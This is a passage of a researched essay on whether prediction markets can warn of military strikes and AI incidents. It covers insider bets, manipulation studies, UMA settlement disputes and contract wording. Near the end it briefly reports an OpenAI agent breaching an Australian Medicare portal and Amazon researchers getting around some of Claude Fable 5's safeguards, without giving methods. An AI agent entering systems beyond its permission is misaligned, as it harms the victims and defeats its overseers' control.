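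Hanson's side replies that competition should force insiders to trade quickly. If twenty people know the date, each wants to buy before the others push the price up. The Israeli case is a small test of this. A reservist, a friend and perhaps five other people allegedly knew the date, yet the contract on an attack by that Friday cost only about 10 cents in the last 24 hours. Fear of prison may make insiders compete less hard than people who trade openly. But governments are unlikely ever to let their officers trade openly on an attack, so insiders in markets on strikes will probably always have that fear.

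Insiders who are short of time probably move prices, as the jump a few hours before the US strike of June 2025 suggests. ACDC notes that professionals avoid moving a price because that cuts their profit, so a sudden jump may mean that a trader is in a hurry.

*Information Leakage at Population Scale*, by Maksym Nechepurenko, tries to measure how much of the news gets into the price beforehand. For a contract that settles Yes, the leakage score is

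(price just before the event − opening price) / (1 − opening price).

If a contract opens at 20 cents and stands at 60 cents a minute before the public learns of the event, the score is 0.5, because the price has risen halfway from 20 cents to a dollar. A negative score means the price fell before the event. The contract on US forces entering Iran by 30 April 2026 cost 33.5 cents just before they entered and scored 0.11.

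Nechepurenko could compute the score for 88 of 12,708 markets on military, regulatory and corporate matters. Only 12 of the 88 kept a similar score when the assumed time of the event shifted slightly. Of 32 markets with publicly documented suspicions of insider trading, the method could score one, on the US securities regulator's approval of a bitcoin fund, and that market scored 0.01.

Vague wording was the most common obstacle to scoring. Fourteen of the 32 contracts depended on terms such as "strike" or "custody", which don't become true at a single moment. Other obstacles included missing prices and events that could not be dated. Among the scored markets, the median was negative in every group, partly because deadline contracts lose value on quiet days. Correcting for that decay raised the median for recent military and corporate markets from −0.55 to −0.34. These results don't support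 the idea that leaks regularly push prices up, but the sample is far too small to rule it out.

### Skilled accounts and what their buying adds

Fan and colleagues most directly tested whether watching the best traders gives a better warning. They separately tested each account's profits from betting on whether events would happen and from betting on when. For each account, they randomly flipped the direction of its trades 2,000 times, flipping all trades in a deadline ladder together, to see how often luck alone would produce as much profit. About 5% of accounts should pass a test at the 5% significance level by luck.

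| | Whether | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts active in at least five ladders | 71,133 | 13,241 |
| Share that passed the 5% test | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Estimated share with real skill | 0% | 1.4% to 3.8% |
| Estimated share with real skill, among accounts in at least ten ladders | 1.6% to 1.7% | 7.0% to 10.7% |

Hardly any accounts were reliably good at predicting whether events would happen, but a few were good at predicting when. Accounts that did well on timing in the earlier half of the ladders were more likely than the others to pass the test in the later half (22.5% compared with 9.0%).

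These accounts don't look much like Van Dyke's. Among accounts in at least ten ladders, the 337 that passed the timing test had a median trading volume of $120,000, against $30,000 for the rest. They also posted their own offers and waited for someone to accept them in 62% of their trading, compared with 36% for other accounts. Someone who knows that bombers are in the air has no time to wait. Most of these traders are more likely to be professionals who notice when a contract with a near deadline is too expensive. The test needs at least five ladders, so it would miss someone who opens an account for one raid and never returns.

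Fan and colleagues predicted whether an event would happen within three days, first from current prices alone and then from prices plus each account group's net buying (purchases minus sales) over the past day. They scored each set of forecasts by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen day before an event above a randomly chosen quiet day, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prices alone scored 0.935. Adding the net buying of all the groups lowered the score to 0.923, probably because it added more noise than information. New accounts and large accounts bought slightly more before events, but including their buying never raised the score by more than 0.001.

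This result counts against building an alarm from suspicious accounts, but it doesn't show that insiders contribute nothing to prices. If insiders had already raised the price from 10 to 30 cents by the time of the reading, the price would include their information and their buying would add nothing to it. The study also took readings only once a day, so it missed the surge of bets in the last hour before the strike of 28 February. The finding is strong for warnings of one to three days, but provides little evidence about the last few hours.

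### Why insiders do best by waiting

An insider has most to gain in the last hours. By then the plan is less likely to change, and the bet attracts less scrutiny. A deadline contract also gets cheaper each day that nothing happens, so waiting increases the possible profit. Suppose somebody had known all along that the United States would strike Iran on 28 February 2026 and had $10,000 to stake on the contract for that date. The table assumes the purchase would not have moved the price.

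| Day of purchase | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 60 cents | about $6,700 |
| 21 February | 20 cents | $40,000 |
| 27 February | 7 cents | about $133,000 |

Waiting four weeks would have multiplied the insider's profit by 20 but cut the public's notice from a month to a day or less. The insider's interests here conflict with those of people who need a warning. More liquidity would not resolve this conflict, because a deeper order book would let the insider stake more in the last hour without moving the price.

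A reader commenting on Sethi's post makes much the same point, that insiders who wait until the last moment give the market little information. The reader adds that other insiders may be pushing prices up earlier, unnoticed. That is possible, and the Maduro bets did begin a week ahead. But if many people had done this before strikes, the median price the day before a strike would probably have been higher than the 32 cents Fan and colleagues found.

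An hour's notice is enough for an airline to turn back a plane that is about to enter the airspace or for a family to go down to a shelter, but not for a tanker to leave port and get clear or for an embassy to evacuate. Even someone watching the market 71 minutes before the news of the February strike would have seen a price of 17 cents, or roughly a one-in-six chance.

### Copiers and foreign armies

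The large traders and automated accounts that copy likely insiders could make the warning easier to notice by turning an unnoticed purchase into a visible price move. ACDC notes that some of the programs look specifically for signs of insider trading and alert their users.

But copiers also follow accounts that are only guessing. Suppose a strike has a 3% chance of happening on any given day of a crisis. Suppose also that copiers cause a price jump before half of the strikes and on one quiet day in twenty, when a new account places a large bet on a hunch. Then about one jump in four would be followed by a strike. Nobody has counted how often no strike follows such a jump, because the studies that describe these jumps start from strikes that happened.

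Copying also makes the insider harder to find, since the first suspicious bet is hard to pick out from dozens of similar ones. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to trace the owners of the Orca accounts through their transfers but could not, because the money passed through intermediary accounts that pool many users' funds.

A price that gave the public an hour's notice of an air raid would give the air defences the same notice. The Israeli indictment says the leak could have endangered the operation and the safety of aircrews, according to JNS. People under the bombs may welcome a leak, but for the government that planned the raid it is a breach of security. That government can change the date, which would turn a correct tip into a losing bet and a false alarm. So if this kind of warning ever became reliable, governments would work hard to stop it. An army that watches the market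 could also learn something from a price that does not move, but a quiet market is too weak a sign of safety to rely on.

### What the law and the exchanges forbid

It is not yet certain that Van Dyke's alleged bets were a crime under the laws in the indictment. US insider trading law developed around shares and other securities, and Mitts and Ofir think most contracts on geopolitical events are unlikely to count as securities. Prosecutors have instead charged three violations of the Commodity Exchange Act, along with wire fraud and an unlawful monetary transaction. The commodity charges depend on whether a Polymarket contract is a swap, a type of derivative that the Act defines broadly enough to include some contracts whose payment depends on an event with economic consequences.

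The defence argues that the law on illegal swap trades doesn't cover bets on prediction markets (Bloomberg, 2026). The court refused to dismiss the case on that ground, but the question is still open for the trial, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026). Prosecutors reply that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" and would be swaps even under the test of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). Their argument is plausible for the removal of an oil state's president, but it would be harder to make for a contract on whether a minister attends a meeting.

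The wire fraud charge has a different weakness, because the defence argues that government secrets are not "property" under that law. Mitts and Ofir foresaw this problem in March, before the charges. They cite *United States v. Chastain*, a 2025 appeals decision on insider trading in digital collectibles, and conclude that the stolen information must have had commercial value to the party that lost it. A raid plan may lack that value because the army would not sell it, even though it is worth a great deal to a bettor.

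If the defence wins on both points, a soldier could still be punished for breaking secrecy rules, but prosecutors would lose their main tools against people who bet on secrets, and Congress would have to supply new ones. Mitts and Ofir suggest that the CFTC could instead act without Congress by stating that Rule 180.1, its general rule against fraud in commodity markets, covers anyone who trades in breach of a duty of confidence to an employer or a government. In February 2026 the agency issued an advisory confirming its authority over prediction markets and announced its first fines, which were modest, against a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast and a political candidate.

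Polymarket changed its rules in March 2026 to clarify that users may not trade on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, or on outcomes they can influence, according to ACDC. The company has also moved to increase its monitoring of suspicious trades since Van Dyke's arrest, according to ABC News. But the main exchange does not require users to identify themselves, so a person whose account is closed can open another. Meanwhile, the US government has become friendlier to the company. The Trump administration dropped a criminal investigation of Polymarket and allowed it to open a separate American exchange, according to Michigan Public. On the day Van Dyke was charged, Trump condemned government insiders who profit from prediction markets.

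Kalshi must verify the identity of every trader. It has opened more than 200 investigations into insider trading, and about a dozen were active when Sethi wrote in early 2026. It can't list contracts on war and tries to avoid paying out on a killing. Kalshi and Polymarket both had a contract on whether Ayatollah Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. When he died in the strikes, Polymarket's contract settled Yes, while Kalshi paid holders the last price before his death.

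Sethi objects that insiders can still profit under this rule. An insider who buys at 20 cents and sees the price reach 60 before the death makes 40 cents a share. The rule also changes what an insider wants. An insider on Polymarket does best if the price stays low until the end, while one on Kalshi earns nothing unless the price rises before the event, and so has a reason to leak the information early. That would help give advance notice, but it would also pay people who push up a price without any inside information.

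Three bills in Congress would restrict prediction markets or who can trade on them, according to an April 2026 description by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC). The Prediction Markets Are Gambling Act would ban contracts on sport and casino-style games, but not bets on war. The Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act would stop elected federal officials, political appointees and staff of Congress and the executive branch from trading on government matters when they have non-public information. The BETS OFF Act would ban all bets on war, terrorism, assassination and government actions, and on any event whose outcome somebody could know or control. In August, ACDC was still urging Congress to pass an enforceable ban on the most troubling markets.

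Mitts and Ofir doubt that the Public Integrity bill would have prevented the bets that made headlines. Separate laws already apply to American soldiers, the bill would not cover an Israeli reservist, and some of the best-timed bets concerned company secrets, including the launch of OpenAI's browser. A ban on war contracts would be more effective on exchanges that obey US law. It might also send the remaining bettors to offshore exchanges, where trading would be thinner and account owners even harder to find.

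ACDC recommends identity checks for all Polymarket users, or at least withholding the winnings from suspicious bets until the bettors prove their identity. This probably wouldn't harm the market's value as a warning, since honest analysts would still get their money. ACDC also proposes limiting how precisely contracts specify a date, which would make the market less informative about timing. In its sample of contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, a winning $1,000 bet made an average of $9,000 if the contract named a single day, $3,000 if it covered up to a week and $1,325 if it covered longer. Single-day contracts are therefore the most tempting for an insider, but they are also the only ones whose prices could show an outsider which day traders fear most.

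## Manipulation and disputed settlement

A soldier who bets on a raid wants the price to stay low until he has bought all the shares he can afford. A government or political campaign might instead trade to move the price and change what people who see it believe. This price manipulation can succeed even if the bet loses.

People often confuse price manipulation with outcome tampering and wording disputes. In outcome tampering, somebody changes the event itself, or the map or news story that decides which side wins. In a wording dispute, traders may agree about what happened but disagree about whether it fits the contract's rule. In a contract on a strike by Friday, for example, someone who buys Yes on Thursday to frighten people is manipulating the price. Someone who persuades a newspaper to report a strike that never happened is tampering with the outcome. If air defences shoot down a drone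 at the border and traders argue over whether that was a strike, they have a wording dispute.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Robin Hanson argues that price manipulators make markets more accurate. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance and a government buys Yes shares until they cost 40 cents. A No share then costs 60 cents and is worth 90 cents on average, so anyone who knows the true chance can expect to make 30 cents a share at the government's expense. The more money the government is willing to lose, the more traders can earn by finding out the true chance. In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson calls manipulators "in essence noise traders", meaning that their trades have nothing to do with what a share is worth.

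*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which a dealer sets the price after seeing only the total of everyone's orders, and one trader wants to bring the price close to a private target. If the dealer expects that trader to buy 1,000 shares, the dealer subtracts 1,000 from the total before setting the price, so the expected buying has no effect. The manipulator's unexpected trades do distort the price, but they also hide the orders of informed traders. Informed traders can then trade more before the price moves against them, which gives them more reason to gather information. An unpredictable manipulator can therefore make prices more accurate on average.

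The argument holds only if someone can find out the true probability of the event. People can pay for polls before an election, but the only people with better information before a surprise raid may be the ones planning it.

Laboratory results are mixed. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran experimental markets with manipulators in 2006. The other traders expected biased orders and discounted them, and prices stayed accurate. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added outsiders who had to forecast an asset's value from its price alone, and gave some traders a stake in those forecasts. Those traders tried to move the price. Hanson writes that two laboratory studies confirmed the theory.

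However, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators could mislead people who relied on the prices. Porter worked on all three experiments, so the results are more likely to differ because of how much money the manipulators had than because rival groups of researchers ran them.

### How long a false price lasts

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, tested the theory with their own money. In 2000 one of them made eleven sets of trades on the presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Market, a small university exchange that limits each account to $500. The trader used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose between backing the Democrat and the Republican, so the trades contained no information. They were all made late in the evening, when few people were watching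 and it was hard to check for news.

They also studied two suspected attacks on TradeSports during the 2004 presidential campaign. On 15 October, one investor's sales drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a play-money site where users could convert their winnings into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, they randomly pushed the price up by 5 points, pushed it down by 5 points or left it alone. The price gap between the raised and lowered markets was 10 points at first, about 7.5 after a week and 5.6 after 60 days.

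| Market | Push | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 2000 | $3,116 in eleven sets of trades | half in two hours, all within twelve |
| TradeSports, 13 September 2004 | 13 points in 14 minutes | about 45 minutes |
| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | 44 points in three minutes | a few minutes |
| Manifold, 2023 to 2024 | 5 points in each market | 25% in a week, 31% in 30 days, 44% in 60 days |

The most likely reason for the difference is the number of people following each market. The Iowa presidential markets had about a thousand active investors, who could compare the price with polls. The average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders and about 25 cents' worth of trading a day. Manifold markets with more traders than the median recovered 33% of the push in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus recovered 47%, compared with 23% for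 the others, though that difference could be chance.

The size of a manipulation may also affect how long its effect on the price lasts. Traders are likely to distrust a price that falls 44 points in three minutes without any news, but they could mistake a 5-point rise for another trader's opinion. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, the effect lasted longer when traders treated the price as evidence, and the price never recovered when they believed it completely.

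Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test with real money, on 110 Manifold markets that paid out in a currency convertible to dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16, and the prices again recovered only partly over the following week.

The encouraging Iowa result may also be partly due to its $500 limit, which stops anyone from keeping the price wrong for long. Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with strict limits, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). In its simulations, where other traders partly follow the price, a rich, biased trader can keep it wrong for a while.

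Rhode and Strumpf also searched New York newspapers from 1880 to 1944, when party officials openly bet on elections on Wall Street. They found 46 accusations of manipulation, fake bets or bluffing. In presidential races the price usually returned to its earlier range within days, but in state and city races some of the change lasted longer. They couldn't tell which accusations were true, so this evidence is weaker than the experiments, but it also suggests that smaller markets recover more slowly.

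### With hours to go

Nobody has run such an experiment on contracts about strikes. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that were less than a week old or due to close within 30 days, which excludes most contracts on sudden crises.

The Iowa recovery was fast by the standards of these studies, but it would be too slow for a warning of an hour or two. If a manipulator had caused the surge of bets in the last hour before the February strike on Iran, and the price had recovered at the Iowa rate, more than half of the distortion would have remained when the strike began. An embassy that had to decide before the strike could not have waited for the market to correct itself.

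Traders may also have good reason not to correct a manipulated price. Suppose a contract normally worth 10 cents jumps to 40 without any news. If one such jump in three comes from an insider who knows that the strike is on, the contract is worth a third of a dollar plus two thirds of 10 cents, or 40 cents. Traders then can't expect to gain by pushing the price back down, even though two jumps in three are false. Insider trading therefore makes manipulation more convincing.

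A government could also use the market to hide a raid by selling Yes shares whenever the price starts to rise. If it sold 100,000 shares at 10 cents and then attacked, it would lose $90,000, mostly to traders who had guessed or known the plan, and that is too little to deter a government. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2003 that the Pentagon's planned market might create a false sense of security as easily as a false alarm, and his warning applies at least as well to a thinly traded Polymarket contract.

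### Bets as threats

A country usually has to risk or spend something to make an enemy believe its threats. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished between making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon and spending money up front, for example by mobilising troops. Walberg (2026), in *The Battlefield is the Next Betting Market*, an essay on the site War on the Rocks, suggests that a government could get a similar effect by secretly buying contracts on its own attack, because the enemy would take the purchase for a leak by somebody who had seen the plans. A few million dollars might be enough to move a thin market, whereas moving a carrier strike group costs hundreds of millions.

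The bet costs a government more if it is bluffing than if it means to attack. A government that spends $3 million at an average of 45 cents a share holds about 6.7 million Yes shares. It makes about $3.7 million if it attacks and loses the $3 million if it doesn't. But that difference is tiny compared with the cost of a war, so an enemy that knew who the buyer was should ignore the bet. The trick works only if the enemy mistakes the government for an insider. A government that wanted surprise would also avoid raising the price, so an enemy that thought this through might read a sudden jump as a bluff.

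Walberg replies that ignoring a genuine leak could be catastrophic, so even a doubtful signal might lead the enemy to disperse its aircraft or raise its alert level. Walberg also warns that a bet meant to scare an enemy may make an attack more likely, because once newspapers report that markets expect war, the bluffing leader looks weak if they back down.

Walberg's scenario is hypothetical, and he gives no example of a government doing this. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that none has tried, because the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, like Mitts and Ofir, looked for suspicious accounts among winners, and a bluffing government would lose its bets.

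The nearest documented case is the attack on Bush's price in October 2004. It cost about $20,000 and brought coverage in *The Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Nobody has established what the trader wanted. The price recovered quickly, but that wouldn't have mattered if the aim was publicity.

### A map and a reporter

The clearest case of outcome tampering in a war market involved a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a particular intersection in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. The exchange settled the contract using an interactive map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. On 15 November 2025 the map showed a Russian advance into the town. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the contract settled Yes and the advance then disappeared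 from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that bettors had put $1.3 million into the market and that some stood to make a profit of 33,000%, which means they had paid about a third of a cent per share.

In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit". It removed a researcher's name from its website the next day, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that it had fired the researcher. The institute hasn't said whether the researcher, or anyone the researcher knew, had placed a bet.

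The timing is also unclear. ISW dates the edit to the night of 15 to 16 November in Washington, but 404 Media reports that the map showed the advance shortly before 10:48 UTC on the 15th, which was early morning in Washington. Some traders also suspect an edit near Kupiansk in October because other maps didn't show the advance there, though maps of a moving front often disagree.

Neither ISW nor DeepState, a Ukrainian project that maps the front, wants bettors to use its work. Meduza (2025) counted nearly 100 active Polymarket contracts on the war in mid-November 2025, with almost $100 million at stake. Markets settle bets using the two groups' maps without their agreement, so the groups' staff could decide bets worth far more than their own salaries.

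Reporters can end up in the same position. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile exploded in a forest outside the Israeli town of Beit Shemesh, and Emanuel Fabian of *The Times of Israel* reported that it had hit an open area. People had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The contract's rule didn't count intercepted missiles, so bettors on No needed the explosion to have been debris from an interception.

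Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, writes that strangers asked him to change his report and that somebody circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change it. One man sent messages about Fabian's family, said the report would cost the bettors $900,000, and threatened to spend at least that much to "finish" him.

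Fabian was frightened enough to consider revising the story, but he left it unchanged and went to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

This kind of tampering does little direct harm to a reader who wanted a warning, because it usually comes after the event or in the last hours of a contract, but it damages the historical record. Anyone who treats settlements as facts would conclude that Russia captured the Myrnohrad intersection when traders thought that had almost no chance of happening, and would blame the market for missing something that didn't happen. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding contracts that depended on maps of territorial control.

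The best measurements of tampering come from contracts on the price of Bitcoin. In February 2026 Polymarket began offering contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes, and anyone holding one could try to win by trading Bitcoin itself just before the deadline. Dai and colleagues found that net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the final ten seconds. In the tenth of contracts with the most unusual late trading, a side priced at 90 cents or more lost 34% of the time when that trading went against it, compared with 1% in normal cases.

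In those contracts, 821 accounts made $8.2 million over two months. That total is a less reliable measure than the 34%, because Dai and colleagues chose the accounts partly for having profited. But the profits fell sharply after Polymarket changed the rule in August to use an average price, which was soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. Under the old rule, 921 such accounts had made $7.4 million in 79 days, and in the next 79 days the same accounts made $8,000.

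Polymarket could protect its war contracts in a similar way. ISW now adds a note to its map while staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final, so Polymarket could wait for the final version or require a second map to show the same change. That would delay payment by some hours without making the price before the event any less informative to readers.

### How Polymarket decides who wins

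Polymarket leaves most decisions to the dispute system UMA. According to Polymarket's documentation, the steps are as follows.

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the contract settles and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. After a challenge, a second proposal starts another round. If nobody challenges that one, it stands.
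4. If somebody does, people argue the case for 24 to 48 hours in UMA's channels on the chat service Discord.
5. Holders of UMA tokens then vote, which takes about 48 hours. The more tokens a person has staked, the more that person's vote counts.

An undisputed contract can therefore settle two hours after the proposal, while a fully disputed one takes three or four days. Since a 2025 update, UMA's system has accepted proposals only from approved addresses, though anyone can still challenge them, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Inexperienced users had often proposed outcomes too early and lost their bonds.

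Disputes are rare. Challengers contest about 1.5% of proposed outcomes, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* quotes a Polymarket spokeswoman as saying that 0.2% of contracts reach a vote. Most disputes are also routine. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because somebody had proposed an outcome too early.

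Problems arise in the few disputes that involve a lot of money. UMA rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, so a voter who thinks the majority is wrong has a reason to go along with it. In October 2025 five accounts held 45.6% of the votes, and thirteen held more than the 65% needed to decide an outcome, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of how these markets work. Some voters also held positions in the contracts they ruled on, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis cited in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026).

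If an event has clearly not happened and Yes shares cost 2 cents, someone who buys a million of them for $20,000 and then gets voters to settle the contract as Yes receives $1 million. UMA argues that a corrupt vote would lower the value of the voters' own tokens. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what a voter could gain from one contract, and that nobody can appeal. They cite a March 2025 contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. It settled Yes, with about $7 million traded, although the two countries had reached no such agreement.

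Liu and colleagues propose letting people appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of anyone who voted for a false outcome. In their simulation, the system would need to pay voters at most about $120 per contract for 99% of the contracts it accepted. The proposal is sensible, but a reviewer helps only when the contract has a correct answer. According to The Paypers, Polymarket may replace UMA voting with a token of its own. A new token wouldn't remove the conflict of interest if large holders could still both bet and vote.

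Most UMA votes probably reach the right answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five language models on 259 disputed contracts, giving them the rules and letting them search for information from before each decision. The best model agreed with UMA 90% of the time. Agreement doesn't prove that UMA was right, and many disputes are easy, but if UMA regularly settled contracts against the evidence, the model would not have agreed with it so often.

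Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict which contracts would end in a dispute, using only the rules and dates. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from unclear facts and conflicting reports rather than from bad wording. That may be true of the average dispute, but a model's failure to spot an ambiguity beforehand doesn't show that there wasn't one, because a rule can look clear until a government does something its author hadn't imagined.

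### What counts as a ceasefire

The United States and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire on 7 April 2026. People had bet more than $170 million on a ceasefire, and traders disputed the settlement, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026).

Polymarket then opened contracts on whether the truce would fail. Struct (2026) lists one that paid if Donald Trump, the US government or the US military officially announced by 15 April that the ceasefire was over, and another that paid if they announced by 14 April that either side had broken it. Both contracts depended directly on announcements, not on fighting. If bombing had resumed and Washington had insisted that the truce still held, both would have settled No. If Trump had accused Iran of a violation on a day without fighting, the second would have settled Yes. A price of 10 cents on either contract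 therefore implied a 10% chance of an announcement, and reading it as a 10% chance of renewed war could have been badly misleading.

The larger dispute came in June, over a contract on a "permanent peace deal". The two countries announced a memorandum of understanding on 15 June. According to The Next Web's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, the contract required a signed treaty or definitive public confirmation from both governments, and a temporary extension of the April truce did not count.

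Traders who bet on Yes cited public statements that described a permanent end to military operations. Those who bet on No pointed out that negotiations were continuing and that parts of the arrangement, such as a 60-day reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, were temporary, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*. One trader who lost about $2,300 told CTech that nobody had published a signed document by the deadline. Trump appeared to sign one only on 17 June.

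By that morning 99% of the voting power had backed Yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). A vote that lopsided could mean the answer was clear to anyone without a bet on No. But a system that rewards voters for joining the majority would tend to produce lopsided votes even on a close question.

Words such as "enter" cause similar problems. The contract on US forces entering Iran by 30 April paid out because of a covert mission to rescue an aircrew, which few people would call an invasion. Its price therefore could not be read as the chance of a ground war.

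### A price for the wording

When a rule is ambiguous, a price combines the chance of the event with the chance that the event will count. If *s* is the chance of the event, *y* the chance that the contract pays if it happens, and *n* the chance that it pays if it doesn't, a fair price is

*s* × *y* + (1 − *s*) × *n*.

Suppose traders think there is a 60% chance of a strike, a 70% chance that a strike would take a form the contract pays out on, and a 5% chance that the contract would pay out by mistake if there were no strike. The fair price of a contract that pays $1 is then 44 cents. A newspaper that treats 50 cents as the threshold would report that traders don't expect a strike, even though they all think one is more likely than not.

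Unclear wording affects the timing information in a deadline ladder much less than it affects the individual prices. If a real US strike on Iran had a one-in-ten chance of failing to meet the rule, whatever its date, the prices on 21 February of 20 cents for the end of February and 75 cents for the end of December would mean true chances of about 22% and 83%. The first is still about 27% of the second, so the estimate of when the strike would come, if it came that year, would not change. This holds only if the doubt is the same for every deadline. An attack just before midnight that the public learns about the next morning may create more doubt about a contract that expired that night than about one with a month to run.

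That happened to a contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any of its bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy made a sale before the deadline and disclosed it on 1 June, when Yes shares were trading at 12 cents, according to The Defiant. ZippFeed reports that UMA voters settled the contract as No because of the late disclosure. Traders were right about the payout, but the price was misleading as an estimate of whether Strategy had sold. A covert strike could produce the same result if it were disclosed after the deadline.

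Trading also continues while UMA voters decide. During a dispute, a price of 60 cents can mean a 60% chance that the vote will favor that outcome, even though everybody already knows about the event.

Two exchanges can show very different prices for contracts on the same leader even when their traders agree, because the contracts settle under different rules. When Ayatollah Khamenei died, Polymarket's contract paid Yes and Kalshi's paid the last price before his death. According to *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?* (Rose, 2026), contracts of this type are usually void if their subject dies.

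If all traders had seen a 20% chance that Khamenei would be killed without warning and a 5% chance that he would lose power in some other way, a Yes share would have been worth 25 cents on Polymarket. On Kalshi, its price *p* would have had to satisfy *p* = 0.05 + 0.20 × *p*, which makes it about 6 cents. The whole gap would have come from the rule about death, but someone comparing the two prices would have concluded that Kalshi's traders thought Khamenei much safer.

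Exchanges can reduce these disputes by writing narrower rules, but narrower rules can make prices less useful. The clause on intercepted missiles gave traders a test that a military spokesman could usually settle. But under that clause, the contract on an Iranian strike that day would have settled No even if Iran had fired a hundred missiles at Israel and Israel had shot down every one.

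## Using markets as early warning of AI incidents

There is no settled definition of an AI incident, whereas people broadly agree on what a missile strike is, even when they dispute whether a contract covers it. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about AI and labels each event automatically, though it doesn't treat the labels as its official view. When ChatGPT failed for users in several countries on 19 July 2026, OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) labelled the outage an "AI Incident" on the grounds that it harmed people who relied on the service. Six days later ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex failed in much the same way, but according to OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) that outage caused no harm as the monitor's framework defines it. A contract tied to these labels would have paid for the first outage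 but not the second.

A fast-moving AI incident is one in which an AI system causes harm, fails, or becomes unavailable to its users with little warning. A market price can only reflect information that some trader has, so a market's usefulness as an early warning depends on who could know about the incident before the public does.

| Kind of incident | Example from 2026 | Who could know before the public |
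|---|---|---|
| A decision to release or withdraw a model | Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 on 12 June | Company staff and officials |
| A hidden incident that has already begun | An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal on 19 June | The company or the victim, once either notices |
| An accident | ChatGPT's outage of 19 July | Almost nobody, though engineers may know that a system is fragile |

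### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the model, with immediate effect. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards.

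Some people at Amazon and in the government therefore had reason to expect trouble, as planners do before a raid. But an exchange would have had only three days to think of a contract on the suspension and attract traders.

Polymarket did list a series of markets afterwards, with different deadlines for when US customers would get the model back. CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) gives the prices on 15 June, when people had traded about $147,000. The last column spreads the same 78.5% over the period, assuming a constant daily chance of restoration.

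| When access returns | Chance implied by prices | Chance at a constant daily risk |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 June | 8.5% | 5% |
| 16 to 22 June | 51% | 45% |
| 23 June to 1 July | 19% | 28% |
| Later | 21.5% | 21.5% |

Access returned on 1 July. Traders were right that the model would probably be back by then, but they expected it about a week too early. A forecast that assumed a constant daily chance of return would have given the correct period a higher probability than they did. One ladder is weak evidence, but the same thing happened with many of the conflict ladders that Fan and colleagues studied.

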